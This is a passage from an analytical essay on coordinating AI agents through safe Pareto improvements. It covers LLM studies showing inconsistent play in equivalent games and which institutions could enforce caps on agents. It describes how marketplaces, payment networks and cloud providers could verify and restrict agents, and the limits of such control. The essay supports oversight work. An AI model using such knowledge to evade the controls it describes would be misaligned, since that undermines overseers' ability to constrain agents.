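*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also offers an alternative to changing the agents' goals. In its example, two countries dispute a sea route. If they share it peacefully, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they fight, both get −10. Under the alternative, the countries write their choices on paper instead of acting directly, and commit to carry out an agreed plan for each combination of choices. Each now gets 3.2 if both choose to share. If only one claims the route, it gets 5 and the other gets 2, and if both claim it, each gets −4.

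Each original payoff $v$ has become $0.6v + 2$, so the countries should choose as before, yet no result is worse for either. The gains come from options that neither country would use alone, such as a lottery over who controls the whole route. An outsider doesn't need to know how the countries made their decisions to check that both carried out the plan. This is useful for AI agents, whose goals are hard to inspect.

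*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players, deliberate waste of value, and contracts with outside investors. Across 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, changed instructions of the kind used in the desert allowed a safe improvement in 6.4 percent of games, and written choices did so in 9.0 percent. Written choices with payments did so in 46.3 percent, although in most of those cases only one player could gain.

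They didn't test bans alone, but their results imply that bans could have worked in at most 7.4 percent of the games. That is how often changing the agents' instructions worked, and the principals can achieve anything a ban achieves by changing those instructions, if the agents may treat copies of the same move as different moves. Real markets are not random games, but a principal shouldn't assume that a ban acceptable to everyone exists.

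Payments don't help the two sellers decide who accepts a cap. Their combined profit is already highest when both are capped, so any safe agreement has to leave that outcome at 0.125 each. It also has to keep the other payoffs in proportion, so raising the 0.094 would mean lowering the 0.141.

An investor could help the sellers earn more. Both sellers would accept the cap, but each would still write down "capped" or "uncapped" as if choosing. They would pay themselves what the original table gives for those choices, and the investor would get the rest of the profit. If both wrote "uncapped", each seller would keep 0.08 and the investor would get 0.09. In return, the investor would pay the sellers a fixed sum beforehand. If each seller writes "uncapped" 53 percent of the time, the investor's share is worth 0.033 on average, and selling it at that price would raise each seller's expected profit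 from 0.108 to 0.125. A competition authority might reasonably consider this arrangement a cartel.

Even a safe improvement may fail to attract both sides. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or their overseers might first lock in commitments incompatible with such an improvement. For example, a seller might already have irrevocably committed to refusing caps, as players in Chicken have an incentive to do.

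### Do agents play similar games alike?

The desert agreement depends on the commissions treating two unarmed demands exactly as they would have treated war, but language models often treat equivalent games differently.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which does not change which move is best. The models' cooperation rates still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, so the strongest agents may be more consistent.

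The names of the moves also affect how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves in the prisoner's dilemma were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture. The story around a game had even larger effects on older models. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the figures from published charts, reports that GPT-4 never cooperated when a dilemma was set at a business meeting but cooperated 99 percent of the time when the same dilemma was set among friends.

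*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found smaller shifts. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made 14 models choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the vast majority of models chose that equilibrium.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), renaming the moves hardly affected the accuracy of models' beliefs about their opponents, but the models still tended to choose the move labelled A. An agent may therefore understand that two games are the same and still play them differently.

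These results are a serious problem for agreements that need an exact match between two games. A principal could first run its agents many times on both versions, but a new model or a reworded prompt might break the match. Bans that pass Sauerberg and Oesterheld's second test are less fragile, because every remaining outcome is better than every original one and the agents don't have to treat corresponding moves alike. The agents still have to avoid any move that is always worse than another, and a model that cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because of the word "Cooperate" doesn't do even that. Software can at least stop agents from choosing the banned moves.

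### Who could bind every agent

Competitors are unlikely to keep to a common cap on their own when each gains from being the only one to exceed it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest enforcing such promises through reputation and legal contracts, and argue that outside enforcement is nearly impossible unless someone can verify compliance from observed behaviour. The organisations whose systems AI agents have to use are best placed to verify the agents' compliance.

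A marketplace can see the prices, orders and messages that pass through it. It can refuse orders above a ceiling or close the channel between two sellers, and it can apply these limits to every agent on the site, as GitHub does with its compulsory delays. But it can't see emails sent elsewhere, and it usually earns more when its sellers sell more. Sellers can also leave for a rival marketplace that has no cap. If both sellers are capped at 1/4, either can raise its profit by 12.5 percent by moving alone. If both move, each one's profit falls to 0.08, but each may still move in the hope that the other stays.

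Payment networks reach agents on many marketplaces. They can verify the amount, the payee and the time before any money moves, and they can add up payments made by different agents from one account. They can't tell whether a low price came from honest bargaining or an invented quote. Each user also chooses their own limits in Google's payment protocol, so the limits protect that user but don't bind competitors. A network that imposed its own ceiling would refuse some legitimate purchases and would face pressure from merchants who lost sales and large customers who wanted exemptions.

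Cloud providers control the machines on which many agents run. They can count copies of an agent, limit its computing power, cut it off from the internet and test that the connection is closed. The content of encrypted messages is much harder to check, and inspecting it would alarm customers with confidential data. Customers who dislike the limits can move to another provider or buy their own hardware. Providers also sell computing power, so capping their best customers' agents reduces their revenue.

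Only the law can bind firms that would prefer to avoid caps, and it applies only within a country's borders. Regulators can demand records and inspect controls, but they usually learn about a violation afterwards, so they need someone else to block the action when it happens. The American market access rule gives that job to the brokers that connect trading firms to the exchanges. A similar rule could require marketplaces, payment networks and cloud providers to apply the same limits to agents, so that firms would gain much less by moving to a laxer service.

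Firms with aggressive agents would lobby for exemptions from such a rule, while established sellers might lobby for tight caps on output. Limits could also come to differ between marketplaces. Under the market access rule, brokers set their own thresholds, and Merrill Lynch set some of its thresholds far too high. If every marketplace likewise chose its own cap, sellers would again compare caps and move to the loosest. The regulator could set a maximum itself, or publish each marketplace's limit and test it with orders that the system should refuse.
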